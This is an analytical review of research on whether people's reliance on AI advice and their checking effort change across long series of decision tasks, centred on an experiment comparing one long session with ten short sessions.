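# Whether people put in less effort and defer more to AI advice as a series of decision tasks goes on

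## How reliance and effort are measured over a series of tasks

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers usually study it by giving people a long series of similar tasks. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave each participant 50 short biographies and asked them to pick one of five occupations for each. Above each biography, participants saw a suggestion from a simple statistical classifier that was right on 80% of the tasks.

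A participant might read the first biography closely and compare it with the AI's suggestion, but by the fortieth skim a line and click on whatever the AI proposes. One explanation, the effort explanation, is that checking is work and seems less worth the trouble after dozens of biographies. Another, the trust explanation, is that the participant has seen the AI make many suggestions that looked right and has come to believe it is reliable, which would have happened just as well with one biography a day. Both explanations predict that people follow the AI more at the 40th task position than at the 1st, so we can't tell from this curve alone which one is right. Measuring the curve reliably also takes some care.

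### Advice with the task and advice after it

The biography experiment used concurrent advice, meaning that the AI's suggestion was on the screen from the start. With sequential advice, the person answers first, then sees the AI's suggestion and can keep or change their answer. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also list advice that the person has to ask for and advice that appears after a delay.

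In a sequential trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of someone, chooses between two predictions about that person and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a written explanation, and the participant has to mark which features of the profile the AI highlighted, as a check that they have read the explanation. Finally, they predict again and give a second confidence rating. The researcher can compare the two answers on each task to see whether the participant changed their answer after the advice.

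Concurrent advice leaves only one answer. If it matches the AI's, the person may have taken the advice or may have thought the same all along, and nothing in the data separates the two cases. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a partial way round this. Their participants sorted noisy pictures into categories and alternated between blocks with AI advice and blocks without. From the unaided blocks the researchers estimated how good each person was and how hard each picture was, and so how likely the person was to be right alone. Call that probability *s*, and let *a* be the probability that someone whose own answer differs from the AI's goes over to it. When the advice is correct,

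probability of agreeing = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

The researchers observe the left side and have an estimate of *s*, so they can work back to *a*. As a check, they ran a second experiment with sequential advice, and the inferred reliance closely matched the behavior they observed there. In their model, *a* depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs gives the advice. It doesn't depend on task position, so studying drift this way would require adding it.

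Sequential advice is more common than concurrent advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used sequential advice and 4 used concurrent advice (some used both). These counts somewhat overstate the imbalance, because the review included only studies with measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures need a first answer. Tejeda and colleagues point out, however, that many real applications show the advice immediately to save time.

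Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice makes people do some thinking that they might otherwise skip, so a sequential experiment could hide a decline in effort that would appear if the advice were shown from the start. A sequential experiment can also make deference seem to grow when participants are putting less effort into their first answers. A bored participant who knows that advice is coming may click anything as a first answer and then take the AI's. Plotting the accuracy of first answers by task position would reveal this.

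### What counts as relying on the AI

Agreement is the share of tasks on which the person's final answer matches the AI's, whether or not the advice changed their answer. Overreliance is the share of tasks with wrong advice on which the person gives the AI's answer. Neither measure requires an answer before seeing the advice, so both work with concurrent advice. Zhang and colleagues used both.

Agreement with an AI can rise without any deference to it, because a person who gets better at the task will match more of the AI's correct answers. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of tasks, and a person who never looks at its advice improves with practice from 60% correct to 100%. Their agreement with the AI rises from 50% to 80%, while their overreliance falls from 10% to zero. The table shows the calculation for five answer options, assuming that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's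 and fall evenly on the four wrong options.

| Participant | Right answers | Agreement | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right alone, ignores the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Always right alone, ignores the AI | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 60% right alone, gives way in half of all disagreements | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Follows the AI on everything | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The flawless participant and the one who defers to the AI half the time differ by five percentage points in agreement but by 55 in overreliance. A study that reports rising agreement without separate results for tasks with wrong advice may therefore have found people getting better at the task. Agreement alone shows overreliance only when it exceeds 80%, because any agreement beyond that must be with wrong advice.

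Sequential advice adds a third measure, switching, which means changing one's first answer to the AI's answer after seeing the advice. Many studies report switches as a share of all tasks, but people can switch only when their first answer differs from the AI's, which happens less often as they improve. In the example above, someone at 60% accuracy disagrees with the AI on half the tasks, and someone who makes no mistakes disagrees on a fifth. If both switch in half of those cases, switches make up 25% of all tasks for the first person and 10% for the second, although both are equally willing to defer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by defining reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own.

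Overreliance is hard to measure because a person and an AI can make the same mistake independently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used a traditional definition, which counts this as overreliance, and ten used a newer one, which excludes it because the advice changed nothing. Such coincidences are fairly rare when a task has five options but unavoidable when it has two, because anyone who is wrong when the AI is also wrong has given the AI's answer. So in a yes-or-no task with concurrent advice, people who get tired and make more errors of their own will show rising overreliance even if they ignore the AI completely.

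Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition of overreliance depends on whether the AI's advice is correct, which people can't know when they decide. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time alone and can't tell good advice from bad does best to follow it on every task. They then get 80% of the answers right, but their overreliance is 100%. Guo and colleagues would call it overreliance only if a person followed the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. This is a fair point, and it matters especially for the trust explanation, since participants who learn over 50 tasks that the AI is more accurate than they are may be right to defer more. Rising overreliance, as usually defined, does show that people are accepting more of the AI's errors, but accuracy has to be measured to show whether they are deciding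 worse overall.

### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments, such as a distance or a price, "the same answer" is too crude, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example in which someone estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, receives the advice 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

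Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, which shows how far the person moved. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, note that a final estimate close to the AI's may come from a person who moved a long way towards it or from one who started close to it and didn't move. The weight of advice is high for the first person and low for the second. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

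The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, a person who first estimates 499 km, is advised 500 and ends on 502 has a weight of 3. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers usually drop the undefined cases, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* does. Over a series of tasks, a participant whose first estimates improve will land close to good advice more and more often, which makes the later part of the curve noisier.

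Average reliance can also hide differences in how people use advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) recalls an older observation about advice from people: a mean weight of 0.3 can come from someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time, or from someone who ignores it on 70% of tasks and copies it on the other 30%. Copying takes no thought, so a gradual rise in the mean would fit the effort explanation better if it came from more frequent copying than if people moved slightly further toward the advice each time. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the spread of weights at each stage of the series.

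### What a trend over task position requires

If overreliance rises from 40% over the first ten tasks to 60% over the last ten, people may have stopped checking the AI's advice, or its later mistakes may have been harder to spot. Researchers can't tell which if everyone gets the tasks in the same order, so each participant needs their own random order, which makes hard and easy tasks equally likely at every position.

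Shuffling the tasks isn't quite enough, because it can give one participant four wrong suggestions in the first six tasks and another none until the twentieth, and early mistakes may affect how people respond later. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested an extreme version of this. Its 116 participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods with an AI's labels, 21 of them wrong. Everybody saw the same pictures, but some saw all the correct labels first and others all the wrong ones. Among participants with training in entomology, those who started with the errors gave clearly lower trust ratings on average than those who started with the correct labels. The paper reports no such gap among novices, who were worse at noticing the errors. These are ratings of trust and the arrangement is artificial, but when wrong advice clusters at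 one end of an experiment, by design or by chance, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the clustering for an effect of position.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the 50 biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong suggestion in each block, and shuffling both the blocks and the tasks inside them. This keeps the AI equally accurate from beginning to end, and overreliance can be measured in each block as the share of participants who followed the wrong suggestion. Each person contributes only ten yes-or-no observations, so detecting a trend requires many participants.

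Even a perfect task order doesn't remove every source of bias. Participants who drop out halfway are probably not a random sample, so the early and late tasks should come from the same people. Practice improves performance with or without an AI, and researchers can measure by how much by including a group or a set of blocks without advice. Outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after a task, teaches them about both the task and the AI, so a rise in reliance with feedback is a different finding from a rise without it.

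### Time as a stand-in for effort

The software in these experiments records response time, the time a person takes to complete one task, but does not measure effort directly. Response times sometimes fall because people put in less effort, but they also fall as people learn the task and the screen layout. A practised reader may check a biography in ten seconds as thoroughly as a beginner does in thirty. Long response times are no more reliable as a sign of effort, because they include interruptions such as answering the door. Zhang and colleagues found that one group took markedly longer on its tasks, and they suspected that the small screens of the participants' phones were the cause.

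Steyvers and Kumar argue that accuracy and turnaround time give only a limited view of how people decide. Response time is more informative when researchers also measure whether people catch the AI's errors. If people get faster and still catch them, practice is the more likely reason. Reduced checking becomes much more likely, though not certain, if they start to miss errors as they speed up. With sequential advice, researchers can also time the first answer and the reaction to the advice separately. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest recording checking more directly, by tracking whether users click on an AI's sources and what follow-up questions they ask. A biography offers nothing to click on, and most experiments with long series have to rely on response time.

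### Why the cause of a drift matters

Zhang and colleagues list seven earlier studies that found overreliance on AI, all with series of 20 to 50 tasks. Such studies normally report one figure averaged over the whole series. If people check the AI's advice less because the series is long, the experiment itself produces part of the overreliance, and the figure is too high for someone who consults an AI twice a day about things they care about. The figure may instead be too low if people come to trust an AI with use, however the tasks are spaced, because an hour in a laboratory gives that trust little time to develop. Published studies can't settle this by themselves. Raees and Papangelis describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored, and Steyvers and Kumar note that experiments have often consisted of a single session.

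Some jobs, however, resemble the laboratory tasks. People who review AI-written code or AI-sorted documents all day work through far more than 50 items in a series. Ibrahim and colleagues give examples of AI errors that professionals missed, including a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. They expect human oversight to remain necessary for legal and social reasons even as the systems improve. Better systems leave reviewers fewer mistakes to find. Someone who checks 200 outputs a day from an AI that errs on 1% of them will see about two mistakes, and most of the value of the job lies in catching them. An employer who thinks reviewers defer more because their effort declines would shorten the stretches of reviewing or put other work in between. Breaks would not help if reviewers defer more because they have come to trust the AI, so the employer would have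 to change their opinion of it.

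## An experiment comparing one long session with ten short ones

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether breaks help by giving some participants all 50 biographies in one sitting and sending the others five at a time, at least an hour apart. Under the effort explanation, overreliance should grow less in the short sessions, because five biographies take little time. Under the trust explanation, it should grow about as much either way, because both groups see the same suggestions from the same AI.

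The researchers suspected that long series of tasks had caused some of the overreliance found in earlier studies in their field. The studies they listed had asked people to judge, for example, the tone of 50 texts, the risk posed by 40 defendants or loan applicants, or the occupations in 20 biographies.

### Four groups and 47 people

The task came from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021). The study took a large collection of online biographies covering 29 occupations and kept the five that a classifier trained on the whole collection confused most: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. People can attempt the task without training, but some of the occupations are easy to confuse because surgeons are also physicians and professors also teach. The AI in that study did about 20 percentage points better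 than people working alone, at least on biographies like those it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues compared four groups, which differed in schedule (a single session or ten short ones) and in whether participants saw explanations. The explanations were colored highlights on the words that counted most for or against the AI's suggestion. In some earlier experiments, explanations had increased overreliance, but the researchers thought that people in short sessions might have the energy to read them critically.

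Participants in the short sessions received a WhatsApp link for each set of five biographies and could open it whenever they liked. The next link came at least an hour after they finished a set, and they got a reminder if they left a set undone for 24 hours. Ten sessions therefore took at least nine hours and could take more than a week. Each set was one of the blocks described above, with exactly one wrong suggestion.

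The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and a survey platform. Everyone got a €10 voucher, and the most accurate participants could win another €5. After the researchers removed dropouts, people who failed attention checks and other invalid submissions, 47 participants remained, or about 12 per group. Their average age was 30, and they rated their English at 3.8 on average, where 5 meant native speaker.

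### Faster answers and more agreement

To see what changed over the series, the researchers averaged the answers of each group at each task position and fitted straight lines through the averages. For a single session without explanations, the fitted lines are

time for task *n* = 24.4 − 0.283 × *n* seconds

agreement on task *n* = 0.714 + 0.0022 × *n*

overreliance in block *b* = 0.454 + 0.0147 × *b*

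In the fitted trends, time per task falls from about 24 seconds at the first position to 10 at the last, agreement rises from about 72% to 82%, and overreliance rises from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. All three slopes are statistically significant in the researchers' analysis.

Ten seconds is probably too short to read a whole biography. In the collection that Liu and colleagues used, physicians had the shortest biographies of the five occupations, averaging 348 characters, or about 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read at four words a second. If the biographies in the experiment were of similar length, many participants were answering by the end without reading the whole text. They may have started putting in less effort, or learned that a phrase like "completed a residency" is often enough to identify the occupation.

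The separate figures for right and wrong advice help here. Zhang and colleagues don't report agreement with correct advice, but it follows roughly from what they do report. Since the AI was right on 80% of tasks,

agreement = 0.8 × agreement with correct advice + 0.2 × overreliance

Agreement with correct advice at the start of the single session without explanations works out to about 78%, from (0.716 − 0.2 × 0.468) / 0.8. The same calculation gives about 88% for the end. These figures are rough because the calculation combines two lines that the researchers fitted separately and treats the first task and the first block as the same moment.

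Participants thus followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Greater deference would produce both increases. Better skill alone would not, because people who improve at the task reject more of the wrong suggestions. Random carelessness alone would not either, because it lowers agreement with correct advice.

Greater deference probably wasn't the only change. Disagreement with correct advice fell by nearly half, from 22% to 12%, while disagreement with wrong advice fell by only a quarter, from 53% to 40%. If people had simply deferred more often, regardless of whether the advice was right, both rates should have fallen by the same proportion. So people may also have become better at the task, or at recognizing when the AI was right.

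Their answers may well have become more accurate overall. The rise from 78% to 88% on four fifths of the tasks adds 8 percentage points to total accuracy. On the remaining fifth, another 13% of participants took the AI's wrong answer, which lowers total accuracy by 2.6 points if all of them would otherwise have been right. Following the AI more was therefore reasonable for someone hoping to win the extra €5, but it would be a problem for an employer who pays people to catch the AI's errors.

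The researchers worried that earlier studies had overstated overreliance by using long series of tasks. The fitted lines suggest that long series may inflate the published figures somewhat, but that people overrely on AI even without them. Overreliance was already 47% in the first block, and it averaged 49% over the first 20 tasks and 53% over all 50. Even if the whole rise came from the length of the series, a 50-task experiment would overstate the starting level by only about 6 points.

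### What happened in the short sessions

The table applies the researchers' coefficients to all four groups, from the first task or block to the last. The final column shows the same rough calculation for each group.

| Group | Time per task | Agreement | Overreliance | Agreement with correct advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanations | 24 → 10 s | 72% → 82% | 47% → 60% | 78% → 88% |
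| One session, explanations | 26 → 13 s | 77% → 84% | 47% → 60% | 84% → 90% |
| Ten sessions, no explanations | 51 → 26 s | 73% → 83% | 56% → 51% | 77% → 91% |
| Ten sessions, explanations | 53 → 28 s | 78% → 85% | 58% → 71% | 83% → 88% |

When the AI gave no explanations, spacing the tasks out seems to have prevented overreliance from rising. Overreliance rose in the single session but fell slightly over the ten short ones, as the effort hypothesis predicts. In the short sessions people agreed more with correct advice and less with wrong advice, which is consistent with getting better at the task. When the AI gave explanations, overreliance rose just as steeply in the short sessions as in the long one, which is what the trust hypothesis predicts instead.

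Zhang and colleagues urge caution about how much explanations seemed to matter, because the groups were small and the data noisy, and they are probably right. One possible reason for the difference is that highlighted words make each suggestion look well founded, so trust builds up faster. But overreliance should then also have risen faster with explanations in the single session, and it didn't.

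The researchers also compared participants' averages over the whole series, and none of these comparisons was significant. The comparisons between the two schedules gave p-values of 0.70 for agreement and 0.21 for overreliance. However, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With ten wrong suggestions per person and about 23 people on each schedule, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overreliance only if the true difference was around 13 percentage points or more. This assumes that everyone on the same schedule was equally prone to follow wrong advice, and the difference would have to be larger if they were not.

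The paper nevertheless describes participants in the short sessions as significantly more overreliant on average than those in the single session. This claim is based on the regression coefficient for short sessions, 0.108, but the model lets one group have its own slope, so the coefficient doesn't give the average difference for that group. The averages calculated from the fitted lines are almost equal for the two groups without explanations, at 53% and 54%. The whole gap comes from the groups with explanations, at 54% and 65%. Since the comparison of participants' averages found no significant effect of the schedule, there is little reason to believe short sessions make people more overreliant.

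Participants in the short sessions took about twice as long per task. They didn't catch more errors, so the extra time probably wasn't a sign of extra care. The researchers suspect small phone screens. Someone who opens a session from a WhatsApp link also has to find their way back into the task each time. The schedule and the device changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The researchers report that time per task fell significantly faster in the short sessions when measured in seconds, but it fell by about half from its starting level on both schedules.

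### Whether the short sessions were less tiring

A fair test of the effort explanation needs one schedule that tires people and one that doesn't. It isn't clear that the experiment had either.

The single session was short despite its many tasks. The fitted times add up to about 14 minutes of decisions without explanations and 16 minutes with them. People can get bored classifying biographies for 14 minutes, but serious exhaustion seems unlikely.

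In the short sessions, five biographies took about four minutes at first and two at the end. Although the sessions were this short, participants complained in the exit survey about how many there were, and the researchers concluded that their schedule had probably not reduced complacency as intended. Being asked ten times for a few more minutes of the same work may be more irritating than doing it all in one sitting. A break restores energy, but it doesn't make the eighth set of biographies more interesting. The effort explanation is about whether checking seems worth it, so it is also compatible with a decline in the short sessions, and the result is hard to use against it.

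Comparing how often participants caught errors at different positions within the short sessions would have avoided some of these problems. The wrong suggestion was placed at random within each block, so some participants saw it first in a short session and others saw it fifth. If attention declines as people work and recovers with a break, they should catch fewer errors at the fifth biography than at the first, and more again when the next session begins. Trust that built up over the whole series would not produce this pattern. The paper doesn't report this comparison, and with about 230 answers to wrong advice in the short sessions, only a large effect would be visible.

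### How firm the trends are

Shuffling the blocks rules out the simplest alternative explanations, such as harder biographies or more wrong suggestions towards the end. The early and late answers also come from the same people, because the researchers removed dropouts. But the researchers don't say how many people dropped out of each group, and people who complete ten sessions may be more conscientious than those who complete one.

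The statistics are weaker. The regressions use group averages instead of individual answers. There are 200 averages for agreement, one for each of 50 positions in four groups, and only 40 for overreliance. Each average covers about 12 people, so one person changing one answer moves a group's overreliance in a block by 8 percentage points.

A share near 50% among only 12 people has a standard error of about 14 percentage points from chance alone, so the points should scatter widely around any line. The standard errors in the paper imply a scatter of only about 8 points. People who follow the AI almost always or almost never would reduce the scatter, since their answers vary little from block to block, but they would have to make up most of the sample to reduce it that much. With a scatter of 14 points, the rise in overreliance would have a p-value of about 0.08 instead of the reported 0.001.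 This is again a rough calculation, but it suggests that the rise is less certain than the paper's figures imply.

Zhang and colleagues also chose which interactions to include by looking at the data. Their model of overreliance has one slope for three of the groups and a separate slope for the fourth, short sessions without explanations, where overreliance fell. Separating that group makes the rise in the other three steeper. With one slope for all four groups, overreliance would rise by about 1 percentage point per block, or 9 points over the series, compared with 13 in the published model.

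The same group has since used a better method in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), which studied how the difficulty of a decision affects overreliance. They gave 200 people the same kind of biographies and analyzed each person's answer to each biography with a model that allows people to differ in how readily they follow the AI. Applying such a model to the individual answers from 2023 would give a more trustworthy estimate of the drift.

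### No answers without the AI

The 2023 experiment had no tasks without advice, so we don't know what the participants would have answered alone. This matters even with five options to choose from, because people and classifiers make mistakes on the same biographies.

To prepare the 2024 experiment, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues picked 30 biographies that their AI had got wrong and showed them to 12 volunteers without any advice. For 11 of the 30, the volunteers' most common answer was the AI's wrong one. The researchers dropped those 11 so that agreeing with the AI's error would suggest a participant had followed its advice. The 2023 paper describes no such screening.

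Coincidences remained common even after it. Participants in 2024 classified some biographies alone and others with the AI's advice, which was always wrong on the biographies of interest. The coefficients for the group without explanations imply these rates of choosing the AI's wrong answer:

| Difficulty of the biography | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% |
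| Hard | 51% | 74% |

So advice had a large effect at every level of difficulty, but for hard biographies most of the apparent overreliance would have occurred without it. The same must be true of some of the 47% in the first block of the 2023 experiment.

If participants independently made the same mistakes as the AI at a constant rate, those coincidences couldn't explain a rise in agreement. But the rate may increase as participants get into the habit of scanning for familiar words. One biography from the 2024 experiment describes a woman who completed surgical training and was later named "Outstanding Physician of the Year". She is a surgeon, but the AI said physician. A classifier of this type relies on which words occur and ignores their order. A participant scanning for familiar words will sometimes make the same mistake without looking at the AI's suggestion. They would also agree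 with the AI more often when it is right, because scanning usually works. The resulting rise in agreement would look the same as growing deference.

People may also learn from the AI what the categories mean. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues admitted only native English speakers with a degree who lived in the US, the UK or Canada, to be sure that they knew the academic system in the biographies. The 2023 participants were a more mixed group. Someone unsure how English-language biographies distinguish a teacher from a professor might learn it from the AI's suggestions over 50 tasks, including the wrong ones. The AI would then be influencing their answers without their putting in less effort or, strictly speaking, trusting it more with use. Having participants classify a few biographies without the AI at the beginning and end of the series would have shown whether their own answers were moving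 towards the AI's.

### From "unclear" to "even increased"

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues took the falling times and rising agreement as a sign that people put in less effort as the series goes on, but they named growing trust as another possible explanation and wrote that the cause remained unclear. In their abstract, they claim only "indications" that common study designs might favor overreliance, and they call for further research.

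The study began as Sven Tong's master's thesis, supervised by the paper's first author, Zelun Tony Zhang. Zhang made the claim more firmly in his own dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), where he describes overreliance as having increased on both schedules and no longer mentions the group in which it fell. He still offers two possible explanations, that the breaks were not effective enough or that people overrely more as they become familiar with such a system, however the sessions are arranged. Later in the dissertation he writes that overreliance tends to increase over time, "likely because users become less engaged".

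Zhang and Reicherts (2025) go further in their workshop paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, writing that overreliance "even increased" when people had only short interactions with the AI, spread over a longer period. They conclude that an AI that gives people finished recommendations makes it hard for them to stay engaged with the task. They mention neither the exception nor the sample size.

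The change was not based on a new experiment. A short review of one's own work has to simplify, and the summary is accurate for the short sessions with explanations. For the short sessions without explanations, the researchers found the opposite. Averaged across the two groups, overreliance in the short sessions rose by 4 to 5 percentage points over the series, about a third of the rise in the single session. That fits the researchers' original suspicion that long series are to blame, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance with 47 people, so it doesn't establish that either.

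The experiment didn't test the claim about finished recommendations. All four groups received a recommended answer for every biography, so the data can't show that people would have stayed more engaged with another kind of help. Zhang and Reicherts prefer AI that supports the steps of a decision and leaves the answer to the user, and they have separate evidence for it. In a study with airline pilots choosing where to divert a flight, continuous hints about the surrounding airports led to less overreliance than recommendations did. They don't report how reliance changed from one decision to the next in that study, so it provides little evidence about drift.

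### No larger follow-up so far

Zhang and colleagues asked for a follow-up with more participants and a less tiring way of handing out the tasks. Three years later, no one appears to have published such a follow-up or a replication of the original experiment.

The 2024 study came closest but had another purpose. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues kept it short, citing the 2023 result as a reason to avoid long series. They could still check whether people followed the AI's errors more often towards the end, since each participant got the tasks in a random order and the study collected 1,000 answers to wrong advice, compared with 470 in the earlier experiment. However, the 2023 trend predicts that overreliance would be only about 3 percentage points higher in the second half of the 19 AI-assisted biographies than in the first, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

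A reliable test would need many more participants than the original. Suppose overreliance rises by 13 points over 50 tasks in one sitting but doesn't rise in short sessions. Under the same simple assumptions about chance as above, researchers would need about 220 people on each schedule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If short sessions only halved the rise, they would need about four times as many people.

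## Other experiments in which reliance rose, held steady or fell

Until someone runs that larger test, the best check on Zhang and colleagues' result is other experiments in which people took AI advice several times in a row. Five relevant experiments have been published since 2024, but they measured different things. One tested whether the same people overrelied throughout, one whether people switched to the AI's answer more often in later tasks, and two whether people used an AI more once they had started. The fifth gives its main results only as averages over 50 tasks. None of the five papers mentions telling participants during the main series whether their answers were right.

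### Logic puzzles with stable overreliers

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicine for a sick alien. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules, for example that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers. Low blood pressure wasn't among the listed symptoms, so participants first had to derive it from another rule. The AI recommended a medicine and named the derived symptom that led to it.

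Two of the five medicines were correct for each alien, but one was better because it used more of the listed symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its accuracy was 70%, with half credit for the second-best medicine. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

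In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. They had no AI, concurrent advice, sequential advice or a random mix of all three, and some worked with countdown timers. Judging by average times, people with concurrent advice got through about 16 puzzles without timers and 29 with them. The timers raised overreliance on concurrent advice from 41% to 59%. Overreliance on sequential advice was 36% without timers and 44% with them. People in a hurry seem to save time by accepting an answer already on the screen, but we can't tell from this whether people without a timer start doing the same just because they have been working for a while.

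To see whether overreliance was a lasting trait, the researchers split participants into two equal groups, overreliers and the rest. They then tested whether a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. It did, with χ² = 19.6 for 130 people without timers and χ² = 16.1 for 136 people with them. For equal groups, these values translate into the share of people who stayed in the same group:

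share staying = (1 + √(χ² / N)) / 2

This gives about 69% without timers and 67% with them, compared with 50% by chance. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that overreliance "remains stable over the course of study".

Overreliance could still have drifted despite this kind of stability. If everyone had adopted 15 percentage points more of the bad recommendations in the second half, the same people would still have been in the upper group, and a test on equal groups in each half would have given the same result. The paper doesn't report average overreliance for each half, so we can't tell whether it rose, fell or stayed level. The paper does show that people differ a lot in how readily they follow an AI and that these differences last at least 20 minutes. A study of drift therefore has to compare the same people early and late.

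The smaller experiment offers slight evidence of change over time. Its 159 participants worked through four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Those who began without a timer were significantly faster in their second untimed shift, which followed a timed one. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people had learned to work fast under pressure and kept doing so afterwards, even at the expense of accuracy. However, the second untimed shift began ten minutes after the first, so practice or declining effort could also explain the speed-up. The larger experiment included people who worked for the full 20 minutes without a timer. Comparing their first and third five minutes would show how much people speed up without time pressure, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

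Swaroop and colleagues also found that overreliers answered faster, which would fit the idea that they check less. But the paper reports correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with p-values below 0.001, which is impossible with about 138 people in each analysis. The numbers may be regression slopes.

### Forty predictions without a trend

Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, come closest to a direct test of drift, although they designed their experiment to test whether people rely more on an AI if human experts helped select the information it uses. They found that people don't. The 216 participants, all from the UK, each made 20 predictions about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease and 20 about whether the home team had won a football match. They earned £0.20 for each correct answer. The AI was right on 65% of the medical tasks and 60% of the football ones.

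Participants answered first and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They disagreed with the AI 2,669 times, or about 12 times per person, and switched to its answer in 45% of these cases. This rate counts only disagreements, so it doesn't fall automatically as people get better at the task.

The researchers fitted a model that predicts each decision to switch and allows some people to switch more readily than others. The coefficient for the round number is −0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. Based on the percentages the paper gives for other coefficients, this is a fall of about 2 percentage points in the chance of switching over 40 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7 or 8 points to a rise of about 3. The interval would be half as wide if the researchers restarted the round numbers for the second subject.

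In Zhang and colleagues' single session, the share of wrong suggestions that participants rejected fell by about a quarter over 50 tasks. Participants in this study rejected 55% of the advice that contradicted them, so a decline at the same rate would have raised switching by about 11 percentage points over 40 tasks, which should have been visible.

However, the model may understate a trend across rounds because it controls for people's confidence in their first answers. Switching was about 5 percentage points higher for every 10-point drop in confidence. The confidence slider started at 0, so a tired participant who left it there would have looked very unsure. Any extra switching would then have counted as an effect of low confidence, not of the round number. A model that left out confidence would show the whole trend.

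Kornowicz and Thommes write that they expected no trend because participants had no feedback. This makes sense, particularly for the football tasks. It is hard to tell who won a match from the number of passes and offsides, and participants' first answers were right only 46% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. They could not find out that the AI was doing better, so they had little reason to trust it more as they went on.

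The lack of feedback can't be the whole reason, because people in the video-search experiment described below turned to an AI more often from round to round, and the paper mentions no feedback. The change in reliance may depend on whether people can judge the advice, which some tasks allow even without feedback. For example, someone who reads in a biography that a person operates on hearts can see that "surgeon" is a good suggestion.

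The sequential design is a better explanation than the lack of feedback for why the results show no sign of declining effort. Participants had to commit to an answer on every task before they saw the advice, so they had already done most of the work by then. The lack of feedback doesn't explain the result, because people can get tired of checking whether or not they learn anything about the AI. Participants may still have put less effort into their first answers as the series went on, but the paper reports the accuracy of those answers only for the whole series.

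### Asking the AI instead of watching the video

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, let people choose whether to consult an AI, whereas the experiments described so far gave advice to everyone in an AI group. Their 917 participants answered nine questions, in three rounds of three, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in short news videos. One group had only the videos, while the others could also use a chat window to question Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. For some participants with AI access, the researchers instructed the AI to give plausible but wrong answers in the third round.

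Participants in every group, including those without AI, answered faster after the first round as they got used to the task. The table shows how much less time people with the AI took than those without it in each round.

| Videos | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, helpful AI | Round 3, deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 7.8% | 16.8% | 15.1% | −1.5% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 16.5% | 30.2% | 37.1% | 24.1% |

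The savings grew because people more often asked the AI instead of watching the relevant part of the video. Between the first and third rounds, the share of questions they answered this way rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. The share they answered by watching that part without asking the AI fell by 10 and 6 points, respectively. The study took about 20 minutes, so exhaustion is an unlikely cause. People had probably learned that the AI was quick and gave good answers.

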